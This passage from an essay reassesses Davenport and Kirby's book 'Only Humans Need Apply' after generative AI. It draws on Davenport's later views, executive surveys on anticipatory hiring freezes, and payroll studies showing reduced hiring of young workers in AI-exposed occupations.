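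This objection is stronger than the complaint that managers are short-sighted. Davenport and Kirby relied on competition to reward firms that augment their workers, but a sensible owner may still automate if workers would receive most of the benefit of augmentation. In that case, better advice to managers will not be enough, and the remedy has to change owners' incentives through taxes, bargaining power or the kind of AI that companies build.

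Economists keep returning to the choice that Davenport and Kirby described. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue for machines that collaborate with people and ask why the industry fixates on automation. Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson have written about how to build "pro-worker" AI. Timothy Taylor discusses their work in *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, and gives his own job as an example of a good outcome. He edits an economics journal, and he now checks many more cited articles because the internet lets him look them up without walking to the library. Telephone switchboard operators fared worse because the new machines did their whole job.

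Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, also complicate the idea that losing the dull parts of a job is good for workers. They argue that the effect depends on which tasks the machine takes. If it takes the simple ones, the remaining work demands more expertise, so pay can rise but fewer people qualify. If it takes the expert ones, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. Davenport and Kirby's nine lawyers, happy to be rid of discovery, fit the first case, but the tenth lawyer might have been a beginner who could do little else.

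## How the book was judged after generative AI

Few people have reassessed *Only Humans Need Apply* since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Davenport has done so most often. Kirby does not appear to have published a reassessment. Most of the book's later reception therefore consists of Davenport's own assessments, which are more critical than one might expect. He still thinks he and Kirby were right about the decade after publication, but he is much less sure about what comes next. Economists and other researchers have tested several of the book's claims, mostly without mentioning it.

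### Davenport's second thoughts

Davenport's last mainly optimistic book on the subject was *Working with AI*, a collection of 29 case studies he and Steven Miller published in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. They found the cases easily, and nearly all the arrangements suited both employer and employee, with the possible exception of an automated hamburger flipper. They concluded that "widespread augmentation is here to stay", but qualified this in a last section titled "If the Singularity Comes, All Bets Are Off". They used "singularity" to mean AI that does everything people do, only better and faster, and expected it to take several more decades.

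Davenport's book with Miller was more optimistic about beginners than Davenport himself was. Several of the people they interviewed doubted that employers would need many entry-level workers, and none could say where experienced workers would then come from. Miller wrote up the more positive findings. Davenport recalled in 2025 that he was not entirely convinced by them, but thought the book "would benefit from some optimism on the issue". His admission is a reason to give the book's reassuring passages about beginners little weight.

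In *A decade of observing AI and work*, a 2023 article for human resources managers, Davenport stood by the main finding of the 2016 book. He and Kirby had interviewed managers and professionals about AI and seen very little large-scale job elimination. He made an exception for structured manufacturing, where each new robot displaced 3.3 workers on average. Companies adopting generative AI still told him, "at least for public consumption", that they were freeing people for work only people can do. He called this the party line, but thought low US unemployment seemed to support it.

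Davenport was no longer sure that the singularity was decades away. He thought call-centre agents, actors and entry-level lawyers had a lot to fear, although he expected mass job losses to take at least several years. In the near term, he thought, only people who refused to work with AI would lose their jobs. He expected job losses to speed up over the longer term, and he wanted preparations to begin for giving people "money to live on and something useful to do". In 2016 he and Kirby had preferred guaranteed jobs to guaranteed incomes, partly because they expected most people to keep finding paid work. He no longer expected this in the long run, and he now wanted people to have both.

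Davenport's short-term forecast hardly changed. In *Cognitive Technologies*, a July 2024 interview with Singapore Management University, he guessed that there would be no massive layoffs for five to ten years. He thought call centres might be an exception, though he expected dissatisfied customers to keep trying to reach a human. He said radiologists were less likely to lose their jobs to AI than to other radiologists who use it, and that even this would not happen soon because there is a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

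By 2025 generative AI had made Davenport "quite paranoid about the future of human employment". A chief information officer at a large financial company told him that its executives were considering changing its staffing from a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom, to a diamond, with few juniors and a wide middle. Davenport asked how the company would fill the middle later if it hired so few juniors, and she didn't know.

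He and other panellists told high-school students that week to learn how AI systems work, become an expert in something and check what the machine produces. This advice was still in the spirit of the 2016 book, but he also asked what would happen to everyone not inclined to become "AI-enabled, heat-seeking missiles", and admitted he had no answer.

### Right for a decade

Andrew Hill had proposed judging the book in 2026, and in March of that year Davenport gave his own verdict. He wrote that he and Kirby had been "correct—at least for a decade", because employers had augmented work far more often than they had automated jobs out of existence. He conceded that he and Kirby had not anticipated generative AI, but wrote that hundreds of millions of people now used it at work and "by and large they are still employed".

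This seems fair as a description of total employment. But ChatGPT appeared six and a half years into that decade, and companies needed time to put it to use. For most of the period they were using what Davenport calls analytical AI, which predicts things like what price to charge. In *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty*, a 2026 interview in Babson Thought & Action, he said that analytical AI "didn't really replace many jobs". The decade is therefore a good test of the book for the kind of AI Davenport and Kirby knew, but a short one for generative AI, which creates content, and the newer agentic systems, which carry out tasks by themselves.

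Davenport also assessed three of the five steps. He thought he and Kirby had been right that most jobs would involve stepping in. In 2016, stepping in meant monitoring, correcting and improving a computer's decisions. He now describes it as keeping your regular job, learning how AI works and applying it to your tasks. The prediction looks better partly because this definition is looser and includes, for example, an office worker who drafts emails with a chatbot.

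People may not be very good at checking the machine's work, which is the part that dropped out of the definition. In his Singapore interview, Davenport cited an MIT study in which 68% of the subjects did not review or edit the AI's work at all. He called this "a bad sign" because he believed that people working with AI get better results than AI alone.

Experiments give that belief mixed support. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to hurt performance on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and improve it on creating content. The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone.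 Combining them usually helped when people did better, and usually made the result worse when the AI did.

These experiments mostly used systems older than ChatGPT, so their averages are out of date, but the pattern still poses a problem for the book. If people help mainly when they are better than the machine at the task, victories like those of Davenport's freestyle chess amateurs should become rarer as machines improve. An employer may still keep a person on for a different reason, which is to have someone take responsibility for a decision.

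Davenport thought stepping narrowly was the step he and Kirby had "probably" got wrong. He now says that almost any job has tasks a machine can do, and that automating them is neither very difficult nor very expensive. In 2016, a software company that wanted to automate the work of lawyers who handle garage door cases would have had to build a product just for them and find enough buyers. A general-purpose language model removes most of that cost because the same system can also do other work, such as drafting a letter about a dry cleaner's insurance. Davenport called this a "relatively minor mistake", but it may not be minor for someone who spent years specializing in such a narrow field.

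Davenport thought stepping aside had become harder as AI became more capable, as he and Kirby had warned. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne revisited their 47% estimate in 2023. They thought AI could now handle much of the social interaction that takes place online, but that meeting in person would keep its value. The book had recommended both work like therapy and work like explaining a computer's decisions to customers. On their view, a therapist who sees patients in person is safer than someone who explains those decisions by email.

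### Cutting jobs in advance

Hill and Vijay Mehrotra had doubted that employers would choose augmentation when machines looked cheaper. Davenport later collected evidence that supported their doubt. He and Laks Srinivasan, his co-founder at the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and published the results in March 2026. According to the press release, which HRTech Cube ran as *Study*, only 2% of organisations had made large job cuts because of AI they were already using, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected AI to make them more productive later.

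Accounts of these numbers differ. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* also gives 90% for hiring, and adds that 60% of organisations had cut staff in anticipation of AI. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, gives almost 60% for hiring. In the Babson interview, the 2% is instead the share of companies announcing AI-related cuts that have the technology to replace those workers.

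Davenport and Srinivasan compared 60% with 2% and wrote that cuts in anticipation of AI were thirty times as common as cuts from actual use. The true ratio is probably well below thirty, because the 60% seems to include cuts of any size, including some that firms had only planned, while the 2% (about 20 of 1,006 organisations) covers only large ones. The 2% would leave out a firm that had let a few people go after installing a working system.

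Even so, most of these firms seem to have acted before they knew what AI could do. Davenport and Srinivasan warned employers against this, and some appear to have regretted it. HCAMag cites research by the firm Careerminds in which 35.6% of employers said they had rehired for more than half of the roles they had cut. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 58% of organisations had not trained employees in even basic use of AI, so they were poorly prepared for a strategy of augmentation.

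Davenport takes the 2% as a sign that AI itself has replaced few people so far. But someone who loses a job, or never gets one, because an executive expects too much of AI is still out of work. Davenport and Kirby argued that firms which automated too eagerly would eventually lose to rivals that kept good people. The rehiring suggests that some firms do correct the mistake, but only after they have laid people off.

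### The young workers nobody hired

Erik Brynjolfsson, who endorsed the book on its jacket, has since produced some of the most detailed evidence on which workers are losing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It divided occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks.

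They found no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

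Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, rather than by dismissing anyone. Young workers already in those occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as did those in other occupations. Davenport and Kirby had imagined a tenth worker whom colleagues and machines gradually push out, but the payroll records show that the tenth worker was more often never hired.

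Brynjolfsson and colleagues then looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic's data on conversations with its AI model, Claude. Anthropic sorts these into uses that automate a task and uses that augment the person doing it. In occupations where automating uses were one standard deviation more common, employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where augmenting uses were more common. For the youngest workers, the original data showed no decline in occupations where augmenting uses were common, but more recent results were mixed.

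This comes closest to a direct test of the book's central claim, and it partly supports Davenport and Kirby. Jobs held up better where people used AI to augment their work, though the benefit went mainly to experienced workers. The data also can't settle Raisch and Krakowski's objection that augmentation can lead to automation, because an occupation classed as augmented one year may later be automated. The Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary*, a study of millions of job advertisements, found AI automating and augmenting work within the same roles at the same time.

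The Stanford economists suggest that codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from textbooks, explains part of the pattern. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on it, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Davenport and Kirby's rule that machines can automate whatever people can codify predicts this quite well. The pattern fits less well with their advice that students learn as much as they can at school, because schools mostly teach codified knowledge. Students would also need practice, which they used to get in the jobs that firms are no longer filling.

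Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. The most serious reason for doubt is that occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. Without adjustments, employment of the youngest workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. However, adjusting for education may also remove some of the real effect, if AI harms young graduates because it can do what they learned. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap is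 larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and that some of the divergence began before generative AI.

Davenport welcomed an earlier version of the study as the kind of careful observation he wanted more of. But he warned against generalising from it, because some beginners, such as digital marketers, were doing well.

National figures also suggest that the loss comes through hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have had 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The shortfall of 1.5 million is about 4.5% of the expected total, far less than the one job in five that would be lost if eight lawyers did the work of ten and demand stayed the same. White-collar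 employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. "The missing workers aren't being laid off", the researchers wrote, because employers had never hired them.

They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. A trend line that ends in 2019 also gives only a rough estimate for 2026. Their figures on job advertisements are a little more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while across the whole economy it had barely changed.

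Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI only superficially, often by buying subscriptions. On balance, the executives expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. In another version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues report that large companies expected to cut staff and small ones to add a few, with fewer routine clerical jobs and relatively more demand for skilled technical workers. These forecasts come from people whose firms had barely begun using AI, so they are weak evidence of what will happen once it is part of daily work. They do suggest that the hiring freezes in Davenport's survey may not add up to a large fall in employment, since other firms may be hiring at the same time.

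Davenport has become blunter about what governments should do. "We need government help for people who lose their jobs", he said in the Babson interview. "And we're doing nothing." Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, made a more detailed proposal in November 2026. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments, and to spend some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This is close to what Davenport and Kirby recommended in 2016. It would also reach more of the people in these studies than help for those who lose their jobs, which would miss 23-year-olds whom no firm has hired.
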